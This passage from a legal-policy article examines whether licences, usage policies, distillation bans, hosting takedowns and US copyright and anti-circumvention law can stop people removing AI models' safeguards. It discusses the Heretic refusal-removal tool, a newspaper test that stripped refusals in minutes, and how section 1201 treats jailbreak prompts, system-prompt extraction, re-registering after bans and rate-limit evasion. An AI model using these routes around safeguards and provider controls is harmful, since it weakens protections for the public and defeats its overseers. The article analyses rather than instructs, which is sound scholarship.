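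Anthropic's policy also forbids using Claude for actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Someone who had Claude write a program to remove Llama 4's refusals might therefore breach Anthropic's policy as well as Meta's. However, the rule appears in a list of fraudulent and abusive practices, so Anthropic may have meant something closer to fraud.

The policy expressly covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. An older copy of Anthropic's terms for Amazon Bedrock also placed Anthropic's own restrictions on Bedrock customers.

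OpenAI promises to cover business customers if someone claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. Under its *Service terms* (2026), customers lose this protection if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features, or if they had no right to use their fine-tuning files to generate the output. Leaving a filter off may be permitted, but the customer then bears more of the legal risk, which is another reason to keep safeguards on.

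### Image models and required filters

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* covers an open-weight text-to-image model. Like Meta's policy, it forbids circumventing usage restrictions or enabling disabled functions. It also forbids circumventing "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model. It omits the word "intentionally", but it refers to using some means *to* circumvent, which suggests a purpose.

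A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must stop using the model and every version derived from it. Meta's and Thinking Machines' policies are much less clear about the consequences of a breach.

A ban on removing protection doesn't cover an operator who never installs a filter. Black Forest Labs addressed this in the terms for a later model, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], which require users to run filters or review images by hand. Such a requirement suits open weights better because an operator who does nothing is in breach.

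| Terms | Safeguards protected | Forbidden act | Intent or purpose | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | Usage restrictions and safety measures | Circumvent or remove | Intent | None in the policy |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Measures in the model or systems built with it | Attempt to circumvent, disable or remove | An attempt, and perhaps a prohibited purpose | None in the policy |
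| Thinking Machines, Tinker | Limits on access to and use of the platform | Bypass | None stated | Suspension, termination, indemnity |
| OpenAI, usage policies | OpenAI's safeguards | Circumvent | None stated | Loss of access or other penalties |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Guardrails in its products | Bypass or interfere with | Intent, without authorisation | Warning, limits, suspension, termination |
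| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.1 [dev] | Protection and usage restrictions | Circumvent or remove | None stated | Licence ends automatically |

### Bans on training with outputs

Distillation doesn't alter the original model, so a ban on removing safeguards doesn't obviously cover it. Companies that object to distillation use a separate clause restricting what customers may do with the model's answers.

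Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, customers owned the output they received but promised not to use it to develop competing models. The agreement made two exceptions. Customers could use output to fine-tune models through OpenAI's own service, and they could use it to build models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they didn't distribute or sell those models. An insurer could therefore use GPT's answers to train an internal program that sorts claims.

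In November 2026, OpenAI spelled out a much broader ban, under which customers may not use its models to supply training material or signals for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". The ban covers example answers, practice tasks and the scores a rival model receives during training. A developer can still use GPT to test a finished model, but not to grade an intended substitute's answers during training. The ban also applies if the developer later reuses the test results for training. Exceptions in a customer's main agreement still apply.

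OpenAI now gives a safety reason for this ban, saying that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". The studies of distilled models suggest that this is possible. But the ban depends on whether the new model is a substitute for OpenAI's, not on whether it is safe. It therefore forbids a rival to train a chatbot even with excellent safeguards, but may permit a specialised model that has none. The rule seems designed mainly to protect OpenAI's business, though it may sometimes also help safety.

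The same update forbids attempts to extract a model's "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards, and requires companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models to get approval first. OpenAI announced the update on October 21, three weeks after publicly describing the distillation campaign against its reasoning models.

Anthropic's restrictions vary between documents. Its Commercial Terms, according to the copy on ConductAtlas, forbid customers to build competing products, "including to train competing AI models", or to support anyone else's attempt to do so. Its terms for schools include the same ban on competing models. Its consumer terms of October 2025 ban developing competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI model, which could mean every model or only those that compete.

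Anthropic's usage policy is broader than its Commercial Terms. It forbids using outputs to train "an AI model" without authorisation and gives "model distillation" as an example. Read literally, this would cover the insurer's claim-sorting program, which doesn't compete with Claude and which OpenAI's exception would allow. An earlier Anthropic policy had a similar ban, but gave "model scraping" as its example and didn't mention distillation.

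Google, Amazon and Microsoft also had terms in 2025 that restricted using their AI services to develop competing models or products. Black Forest Labs lets people use images generated by FLUX.1 [dev] commercially, but not to train a competitive model.

Thinking Machines forbids customers of Tinker, its training platform, to use the service to develop competing products, although the service exists to produce new models. It wrote those terms in January 2026, six months before it released its own model, Inkling. A customer who uses Tinker to build a general-purpose chatbot could now be competing with Inkling. The company presumably doesn't want to sue ordinary customers for using its product, but the wording doesn't rule that out. The policy for Inkling doesn't ban training other models on Inkling's outputs.

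### Terms attached to datasets

A ban on training with a model's outputs applies most clearly to the customer who agreed to it, and much less clearly to someone else who trains on a dataset of those outputs that the customer published.

The restrictions in OpenAI's November policy apply to customers who prepare or supply training material for another party, "even if you do not train the resulting model". A customer who sells a collection of GPT's answers to a rival developer is therefore in breach. If the rival has no agreement with OpenAI, the policy probably does not bind it.

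A dataset's publisher can also attach terms to the dataset itself. When Stanford researchers released Alpaca in 2023, they restricted it to non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing models. Databricks had its own employees write the examples for Dolly, which allowed it to license the dataset for commercial use. Although the two datasets are similar as training data, a company that wants to sell its model can use only Dolly's without breaking the dataset's licence.

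A permissive licence on a dataset doesn't prove that a buyer is free to use it, because the publisher may have broken an agreement by releasing the data. A buyer would want to know which model produced the answers and what that model's provider allowed. Tinker requires customers to guarantee that they have all the rights needed to use the data.

Some model licences also cover students trained on the model's outputs. The Open RAIL++-M licence that ByteDance used for some image models in 2024 permits distillation, but it counts a student trained on the model's synthetic output to perform similarly as a derivative of the model. Anyone who releases a derivative has to include at least the same restrictions on use. This addresses the safety concern more directly than a ban on competitors does, although the restrictions are only legal and can't make the student refuse anything.

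### Permissive licences

Many open-weight models are released under Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard software licences that have no acceptable use policy and don't ban removing safeguards or training on a model's outputs. Both let people use, change and redistribute a work for almost any purpose. MIT mainly requires them to keep the copyright and licence notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed, and it includes a licence to relevant patents.

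Moonshot released Kimi K2 under an MIT licence with one addition, which requires companies with very large products to display the model's name. The security firm that trained Kimi K2 can therefore train away the refusals without breaching Moonshot's terms. Tinker requires its users to follow the model maker's terms, so in this case that requirement adds no restriction on removing safeguards. If the firm had started from Llama 4 instead, the same change would probably have been a breach.

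Developers in the US have recently moved towards permissive licences. On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. Meta distilled it from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Google's Gemma 4 12B weights are also under Apache 2.0, according to Towards AI's *TAI #208*. Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own terms and a list of prohibited uses.

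Competition seems to be the main reason for the change in licence. The programmer Simon Willison argued in April 2025 that good alternatives were making Llama's licence a liability, and that its limits could be enough to make developers choose another model. In *46 posts tagged “meta”* (2026), he welcomed Muse Glimmer's licence as an improvement on Llama's "janky" ones. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) described the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg published an essay on the day of the release and criticised American restrictions that he thought benefited foreign laboratories.

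The change helps honest users, who no longer need legal advice on whether fixing over-refusal counts as circumvention. But Meta also gave up a contractual ban it had applied to Llama 4. Removing the refusals from Muse Glimmer does not break its licence, whatever the person intends to do next, though the law still applies to how they use the model.

Thinking Machines tried to combine the two approaches. It released Inkling under Apache 2.0 but published a separate model policy, which it says binds anyone who downloads or uses the weights. The Apache licence lets people modify the model for any purpose, while the policy restricts its uses and at least some modifications.

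One Hugging Face user, xlr8harder, has published *Inkling*, an independent copy of the model, under Apache 2.0 alone. According to its page, the model policy is neither part of that licence nor a condition of downloading, using or changing the copy. The page leaves open whether a person might have made a separate agreement with Thinking Machines. Someone who downloads the weights there may never see the policy or click to accept it. NVIDIA's hosted trial adds NVIDIA's own model agreement, so the same model is available under three sets of terms, depending on where a person gets it.

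## Whether those terms can be enforced

Suppose Meta sues the novelist who removed Llama 4's refusals to get a more convincing villain. To win a contract claim in a US court, Meta would have to prove that the novelist agreed to its terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss the court can remedy. To win against a reader who downloaded the edited model from the novelist, Meta would also have to show that the terms bound the reader.

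In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford intellectual property law professor Mark Lemley argue that AI companies would struggle to enforce most of these terms. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts, but none had asked a court for damages or an order against someone who broke its model terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) noted that no court had tested clauses on responsible use. Predictions about how such a case would go therefore rest on older disputes over software, websites and song lyrics.

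### Agreement, reach and loss

A licensor that controls the download can easily prove that users agreed to its terms. Most US courts hold people to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, and a click on "accept" is better evidence of agreement. Meta requires that click on its official download pages, and Anthropic requires it when users open an account.

Terms are harder to enforce when someone can get the model without seeing them. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued a company that had collected public pages from Facebook and Instagram. The court rejected the contract claim because Bright Data could reach those pages without logging in, and so without using an account that the terms covered. Thinking Machines would have similar difficulty enforcing its model policy against anyone who downloaded the independent copy of Inkling, which doesn't come with the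 policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' public descriptions don't mention it, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

A contract also binds only the people who made it. If the novelist uploads the edited Llama without Meta's licence, a reader who downloads it hasn't agreed to Meta's terms. Meta could sue the novelist for leaving the licence out, but the reader would keep the model. People regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists replacing an AI-specific licence with an ordinary one as a source of "severe legal uncertainty" for later users.

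Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions on a product against its next owner, mostly where the terms were attached to a particular object or program and appeared again for each new user. A licence file in the same folder as a model's weights is closer to this than terms attached to a chatbot's answers, but anyone who re-uploads the model can delete the file.

Financial loss may also be hard to prove. Meta gives Llama away, so it loses no fee from the novelist's breach, and if someone misuses the edited model, the harm falls mostly on other people. Meta might claim damage to its reputation, but would have trouble putting a figure on it. It could instead ask a court to order the novelist to stop, but that wouldn't recall the copies readers already have. If a rival distills a company's closed model, the company can point to lost sales, but it would need to show how much of the rival's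 success came from the model's outputs rather than the rival's own work.

The providers of closed models have less need of a court in the first place, because they can close a customer's account.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright would solve many of these problems. A copyright owner can sue people it has never dealt with, because anyone who copies the work without permission infringes. An owner who registered the work in time can also claim damages within a range set by statute, without proving a loss. If Meta owned a copyright in Llama's weights, anyone who wanted to copy them would need Meta's permission, even if they had never seen the licence.

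Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, for two reasons. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office asks whether a person "actually formed" the creative elements of the work. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but a program sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

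They also doubt that a developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data, because collecting nearly everything on the public internet is probably not creative enough to qualify. A developer would be foolish to make that argument anyway, since it would be agreeing with the writers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain their works. The software that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but users can easily replace it.

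The best reply is that a compiled program is also a long string of numbers that no person wrote digit by digit, and US courts protect it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* makes this comparison but accepts that no programmer controls how the weights come out. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program is a translation of text a programmer wrote, while weights have no such original. Their answer is good for most of the training but a little weaker for the later stages, when people may write example answers by hand and decide in detail how the model should behave. A sympathetic court might find enough authorship there.

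No court has settled the matter. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that a copyrighted work must have a human author, as Ham explains in a post on AI-generated works. The ruling makes the developers' position harder to defend, but Thaler had named a machine as the sole author, whereas a company claiming copyright in its weights would name its engineers.

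The EU's separate database right might also protect model weights, since it rewards investment and requires no creativity. The US has no equivalent. But the EU's highest court has limited the right to investment in gathering existing data, and training creates the weights, so the right may not protect them either.

### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects model weights, breaking their licence isn't always infringement. A copyright licence is permission to do things that would otherwise infringe, such as copying or adapting the work. Some of its terms are conditions, which limit that permission. Someone who copies the work while ignoring a condition does so without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement. Other terms are only promises, called covenants. Breaking one doesn't remove the permission to copy, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

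The leading case on free licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for controlling model railways. Its licence let people copy and change the files if they kept the authors' credits and marked their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product and did neither. Katzer argued that he had at most breached a contract. The appeals court held that the terms were enforceable conditions, so he could be liable for copyright infringement even though Jacobsen charged nothing for the software. The ruling matters for open-weight models because their makers usually charge nothing either.

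*MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010) limited when breaking a software license counts as copyright infringement. Blizzard's terms for the game *World of Warcraft* forbade players to use programs that played for them. The court held that players who did so broke their contract but didn't infringe Blizzard's copyright, because the ban had too little to do with the rights that copyright gives an owner.

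Like Blizzard's ban, much of a typical acceptable use policy prohibits conduct that doesn't itself infringe copyright. Using Llama to harass someone is a misuse of the model, but it doesn't involve copying or adapting the weights in a way the licence doesn't allow. Training away Llama's refusals does adapt the weights, and copyright gives the owner control over adaptations. If copyright protects the weights and a court reads the clause as a condition of the licence, Meta could enforce its ban on removing safety measures more easily than most of its other rules.

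Black Forest Labs has a further advantage because its licence for FLUX.1 [dev] ends automatically when a user breaches it. Any copying after that would be without permission, even if the term the user broke was only a promise and not a condition of the licence.

All of this depends on the weights being protected by copyright. If they aren't, people don't need permission to copy them, so the licensor has no permission to withdraw. A licensor in that position can't use *Jacobsen* and has to rely on contract law.

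### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract claims arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts apply this rule even to some material that copyright doesn't protect, reasoning that Congress left such material free for everyone to use and a state shouldn't be able to undo that.

Courts disagree about whether federal copyright law overrides contracts that restrict how material is used. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a database of telephone listings under a licence that forbade commercial use, and a customer resold the listings online. The court enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract isn't equivalent to a copyright because it binds only the parties to it, while a copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed this decision.

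The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided the other way in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It didn't own the lyrics, but its terms forbade copying the transcriptions. It sued Google for displaying them in search results. The court held that this was in substance a copyright claim and rejected it.

A California judge, William Alsup, reached a similar result on different grounds in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had sued over the copying of public posts that its users owned. Alsup thought that enforcing X's terms would let the company "entrench its own private copyright system", which would conflict with the purposes of federal copyright law. He distinguished these mass terms from a contract that two sophisticated companies had negotiated.

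Henderson and Lemley think that bans on distillation are the terms most likely to fail. They consider the situation in *Genius* almost the same, because AI companies disclaim ownership of their models' answers and then restrict what people may build with those answers. Courts have also refused to enforce copyrights whose owners used licences to stop customers from competing, as in *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), where the licence forbade competition for 99 years.

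The companies have decent replies. *ProCD* is still good law in several circuits, and Alsup's reasoning doesn't cover a large customer that negotiated its agreement with OpenAI. The 2026 allegations also involve thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a claim about deceiving a provider to get access is harder to describe as a copyright claim than one about reusing its answers. The outcome is hard to predict in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Henderson and Lemley list its appeals court as only "perhaps" rejecting *ProCD*.

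Responsible-use terms are more likely to be enforceable. A ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code protects privacy or public safety, and many courts will let a contract claim go ahead if it involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Clauses against removing safeguards are harder to classify. They exist for safety, but they forbid changing the weights, and Henderson and Lemley count restrictions on modification among the terms most exposed to preemption. The similarity between removing safeguards and adapting a work would therefore help Meta if copyright protects Llama, but could defeat its contract claim if copyright doesn't.

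AI companies may also not want a ruling. They train on material from websites whose terms often forbid it. If a company persuaded a court to enforce its own terms, website owners could cite the decision against it. If it lost, both its terms and other companies' terms would become weaker. These risks probably partly explain why AI companies haven't sued, although the cost of suing and the difficulty of discovering breaches must also be reasons.

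Many models have no such terms to enforce. *Current Model Cards* found that 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that even licences written to promote responsible use can't control later harm on their own.

Terms that may be unenforceable can still affect people's behaviour. A company can currently send a legal notice without first establishing that it would win, and few individuals will pay a lawyer to find out whether it would. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses two possible reforms: voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

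### Meta's notices in 2023 and 2026

Meta had offered the weights of the original Llama only to approved researchers, but they leaked. In March 2023, Meta asked GitHub, the main site for sharing software, to cut off access and take action against the account holder. In its notice, Meta (2023) stated under penalty of perjury that it was acting for the owner of "an exclusive right that is allegedly infringed".

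Notices like this work because US copyright law protects a host from liability for its user's infringement if it promptly removes the material after a valid notice. The host doesn't have to decide whether weights have copyright, and it has little reason to risk liability by leaving them up. The user can send a counter-notice, and the claimant then has about two weeks to sue before the host may restore the material. In 2023, some of the people Meta had targeted contested the notices, copies were spreading quickly, and Meta eventually gave up.

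In May 2026, Meta sent a legal notice to the project behind Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automatically removes models' refusals. A services provider representing Meta emailed the notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The project announced the notice on Reddit's forum for people who run models on their own computers. It said it was "recanting" its Llama derivatives, and removed them from every repository of weights under its control.

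AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the project used the rest of the statement to mock Llama for trailing 168 models from 23 competitors on a public leaderboard, and to point out that Meta itself faced lawsuits and investigations over how it had made Llama. The project also opened a mirror of its code on Codeberg, a German site, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider.

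The public accounts don't give the text of the notice, the versions of Llama it covered or the legal claims it made. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* suggests that Meta probably relied on the restrictions in Llama's licence. Meta could have invoked the ban on removing safety measures, made a copyright claim, or objected to the models' names, since its licence for Llama 3.1 requires the name of any derivative to begin with "Llama". It is also unclear whether Meta threatened to sue.

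The notice is therefore poor evidence that the safeguard clause is enforceable. The project complied without a court ruling, and it may have decided that a few Llama derivatives weren't worth a dispute with Meta. Heretic stayed on GitHub. The project's promise didn't cover Llama models that other people had altered with the tool, because the project didn't control them.

### The Financial Times and Alice investigation

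On May 25, the *Financial Times* published the results of tests it had carried out with Alice, an AI safety group, in an article that The Irish Times also ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The *Financial Times* used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had declined to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

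Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models since its release in 2025, and had downloaded them 13 million times. These are the developer's own figures, and one person or automated system can account for many downloads. Weidmann also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The tests show that removal had become quick and easy, and that the altered models would answer requests the originals refused. The article doesn't report whether the answers on weapons would have worked, or compare them with what a search engine would find, so it gives little evidence of how much the models would help an attacker. The stories about child abuse, by contrast, are harmful in themselves.

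The companies' replies show that they were relying little on licences. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses models before release and holds back any that pose a catastrophic risk it can't sufficiently reduce. GitHub said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. That policy gives GitHub no obvious reason to remove Heretic. Alice had not notified Meta, Google or GitHub before giving its findings to the newspaper.

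### Hugging Face's policy and removals

Most altered models are on Hugging Face, so its rules matter more in practice than most licences. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Comparing this figure with Weidmann's 3,500 would not measure growth, because Weidmann counted only models made with one tool. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count misses untagged altered models and may include some that still refuse many requests.

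Hugging Face's content policy doesn't forbid removing a model's refusals. The May 11, 2026 version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can also restrict other models case by case if it sees an emerging risk. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets out no criteria or procedure and doesn't guarantee that the uploader will be notified.

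Much depends on what "designed" means. A model that answers everything will write malicious code if someone asks, but its maker may have intended it for novelists or security analysts. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research on a single refusal direction laid the groundwork for abliteration, felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be allowed.

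In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised that it had been altered for offensive cyber work. On November 11, Stokel-Walker found that another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available to anyone who accepted some conditions, along with an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the uploader, that GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

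Hugging Face removed one model but left others up, including models from other uploaders that openly advertised offensive uses. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. How a model is advertised therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference. If it did, an uploader could keep a model online by renaming it. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about its decisions, and it may just be responding to complaints as they arrive.

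Hugging Face's moderation of image models has also drawn criticism. The research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing models on the site produced fake nude pictures without users having to bypass a safeguard, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). A rule against removing safeguards would not address models that had hardly any to begin with.

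### Takedowns and reposting

A private takedown can succeed where a lawsuit would probably fail. Hugging Face can remove a model without proving that anyone agreed to a licence, that copyright covers the weights or that somebody has lost money. It can act against an anonymous uploader in another country, and it can remove an altered version of a model even if the licence permits the alteration, as with Meta's Muse Glimmer. This freedom also makes mistakes more likely, and if Hugging Face removes a security firm's legitimate model, the firm cannot appeal to a judge.

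The effect of taking down an altered model depends partly on how hard it is to make another. Taking down an altered Llama 3.3 achieves little, because a newspaper could produce another in ten minutes. Taking down an altered GLM-5.3 would achieve more, because editing that model cost Anthropic's researchers thousands of dollars. Someone who couldn't find a finished copy would have to pay for the work and know how to do it. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but mass distribution makes altered models available to everyone else.

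That benefit lasts only until someone who has a copy posts it again. In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them elsewhere. The ban made the models harder to find on the site best known for them, but the advance warning gave people time to save copies.

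Heretic's supporters are preparing for the same thing. In a post declaring the project "under attack", the Heretic Project rated access to its models as one of its weakest points, because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face and only a few people had copied some to ModelScope, a Chinese site. It has since put official releases of the program on IPFS, a network where many computers can hold the same file and no single host can delete it. Those files are only 200 to 300 kilobytes each. Large models are much more expensive to store and share, so their removal from Hugging Face may still limit access to them for some time.

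## Anti-circumvention and computer-access law

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and a host can remove only what is on its own site. Two US federal laws apply more broadly. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 mainly to deter piracy of films, music and software, forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, from 1986, forbids using other people's computers without authorisation.

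If section 1201 covered refusal removal, Meta could use it against someone who had never seen Llama's licence. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss, which would help a company that gives its model away. But the section has several requirements, and it is hard to show that refusals meet them.

### The elements of section 1201

Section 1201 applies when someone circumvents a "technological measure" that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Recent disputes over collecting online data have tested most parts of that rule.

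Section 1201 covers a technical barrier only if it protects a copyrighted work. Google sued SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results, for getting past SearchGuard, a system that checks whether a query comes from a real person's browser. In July 2026 a judge dismissed the suit but allowed Google to refile it, according to Mike Masnick (2026) at the technology blog Techdirt. The judge held that section 1201 doesn't cover barriers to search results that contain nothing protected by copyright. Other results include pictures that Google licenses from their owners, but Google hadn't alleged that it put up SearchGuard with the owners' authority.

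Nobody knows yet whether copyright protects an AI model's weights. If it doesn't, section 1201 doesn't protect a lock that guards only weights. A cloud company that runs its own filter around another company's model might also have to show that the model's owner authorised it.

A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, people must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to it. A password requirement is one example. Even a weak measure can meet this definition. In 2000, a New York court rejected the argument that the encryption on DVDs was too weak to count.

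A request to stay out isn't enough, however. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher of CNET complained that OpenAI's programs had ignored its robots.txt files, which list the pages a website asks such programs not to visit. The court dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

The lock also has to control *access*, because section 1201 doesn't forbid people to get past a lock that only controls copying. In *UMG v. Suno*, record companies allege that Suno, which makes a music generator, collected recordings from YouTube by defeating a "rolling cipher", a changing code meant to stop people downloading the files. Suno replied that the cipher restricts copying rather than access, since anyone can listen to the recordings on YouTube. If Suno is right, it is hard to see how a model's refusals could control access, since the user can still run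 the whole model.

The definition of circumvention is much broader and includes decrypting a work, as well as avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a measure without the copyright owner's authority. Fine-tuning that suppresses a model's refusals "removes" or "impairs" them in the ordinary sense of those words, so a person accused of circumvention would have to argue mainly that the refusals were never an access control.

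Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must also have some connection to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued a company whose universal remote control bypassed a security code in the maker's software. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim. It held that section 1201 covers only access reasonably related to the rights copyright protects, and homeowners who open their own garages don't infringe any copyright.

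In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the *World of Warcraft* case, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to follow that decision. MDY's program evaded Warden, the software Blizzard used to detect automated play and cut players off. The court held MDY liable for supplying a circumvention tool even though the players hadn't infringed copyright.

This split could matter to the novelist who edits Llama's weights to write a better villain and isn't pirating anything. Under *Chamberlain*, Meta would probably lose unless it could show that the editing itself infringed copyright. Under *MDY*, Meta wouldn't have to show that, but it would still have to prove every other element. The split therefore matters only if a court first accepts that the model's refusals control access to a work.

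### The ban on supplying tools

Section 1201 separately forbids supplying circumvention tools. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) describes two such bans. Section 1201(a)(2) covers tools that defeat access controls, such as a password on a media file. Section 1201(b) covers tools that defeat measures protecting the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as technology that prevents copying.

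A tool can fall under these bans if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its supplier markets it for circumvention. Giving the tool away for free is not a defence. If refusals counted as access controls, the bans would very likely cover Heretic, since its whole purpose is to remove refusals.

An exemption wouldn't help Heretic's developer. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain users from the ban on circumventing access controls, but not from the bans on circumvention tools, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). A researcher with an exemption may therefore be allowed to circumvent an access control even though nobody else may sell or give them the software to do it.

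Most refusals don't protect anyone's exclusive rights, but a few arguably do. For example, developers train models to decline requests for complete song lyrics or chapters of a novel, which limits copying. A music publisher could argue that a program that removes all refusals removes these too, and so falls under section 1201(b). The developer could fairly respond that song lyrics had little to do with why anyone designed or used the program.

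### Section 1201 applied to five acts

In 2023 and 2024, researchers asked for an exemption that would let them test the trustworthiness of AI models without fear of liability under section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against it, largely because the Office thought section 1201 didn't forbid most of what the researchers wanted to do. The Office's reasoning covers only closed models on their providers' servers, so the answers below on downloaded and encrypted weights rest on the statute and older cases.

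| Act | What might control access | Does section 1201 probably apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Using a jailbreak prompt | Filters and trained refusals | No |
| Opening a new account after a ban | The login system | No, if the new credentials are valid |
| Harmful fine-tuning through a provider's service | The login system, a data screen and trained refusals | No |
| Editing downloaded weights | Trained refusals | No |
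| Breaking encryption to obtain weights | The encryption | Yes, if the encrypted file contains a copyrighted work |

**Jailbreak prompts.** The Copyright Office divided a chatbot's safeguards into external filters, hidden instructions that the provider adds to a user's prompt, and safety training. It thought none of them controls access, because users don't have to supply any particular information to get past them and "a near infinite variety of prompts" will work. It also doubted that a jailbreak circumvents anything, because the system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other and the user gets into trouble only for breaking the provider's terms.

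The absence of any key is a stronger reason to doubt that a refusal is an access control than the number of prompts that get through, since an easily opened lock can still count. It is also hard to identify a work that the refusal would protect. The user already has access to the model, and the harmful answer doesn't exist until the model writes it. That answer probably has no copyright anyway, because it has no human author. A refusal of this kind shapes the output rather than controlling access to a work.

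The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, disagreed about jailbreaks that extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that companies often train it not to reveal. NTIA thought that a researcher who used such a jailbreak would be circumventing a technological measure. The Office didn't accept this. NTIA's example fits the statute better than a question about weapons does, because people wrote the instructions in advance and the refusal keeps the user from reading them. But the refusal still doesn't require a key, and very short instructions might not qualify for copyright.

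**New accounts after a ban.** The Office called systems that check a user's credentials a "paradigmatic example" of an access control, and warned that hacking one could violate section 1201. A banned researcher who signs up again with a different phone number and credit card isn't hacking the login system, which receives valid credentials and works as its owner intended. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even when the person had no right to use them. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), for example, the defendant had used a password that the plaintiff had issued, and the court ruled that this wasn't circumvention.

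The Office reasoned in much the same way about rate limits, which stop users from sending too many requests in a short time. A rate limit requires people to hold back, not to supply information. Software that waits before trying again complies with the limit. Switching between network addresses looks more like evasion, but the Office thought this probably wasn't circumvention either, though it called the evidence "thin".

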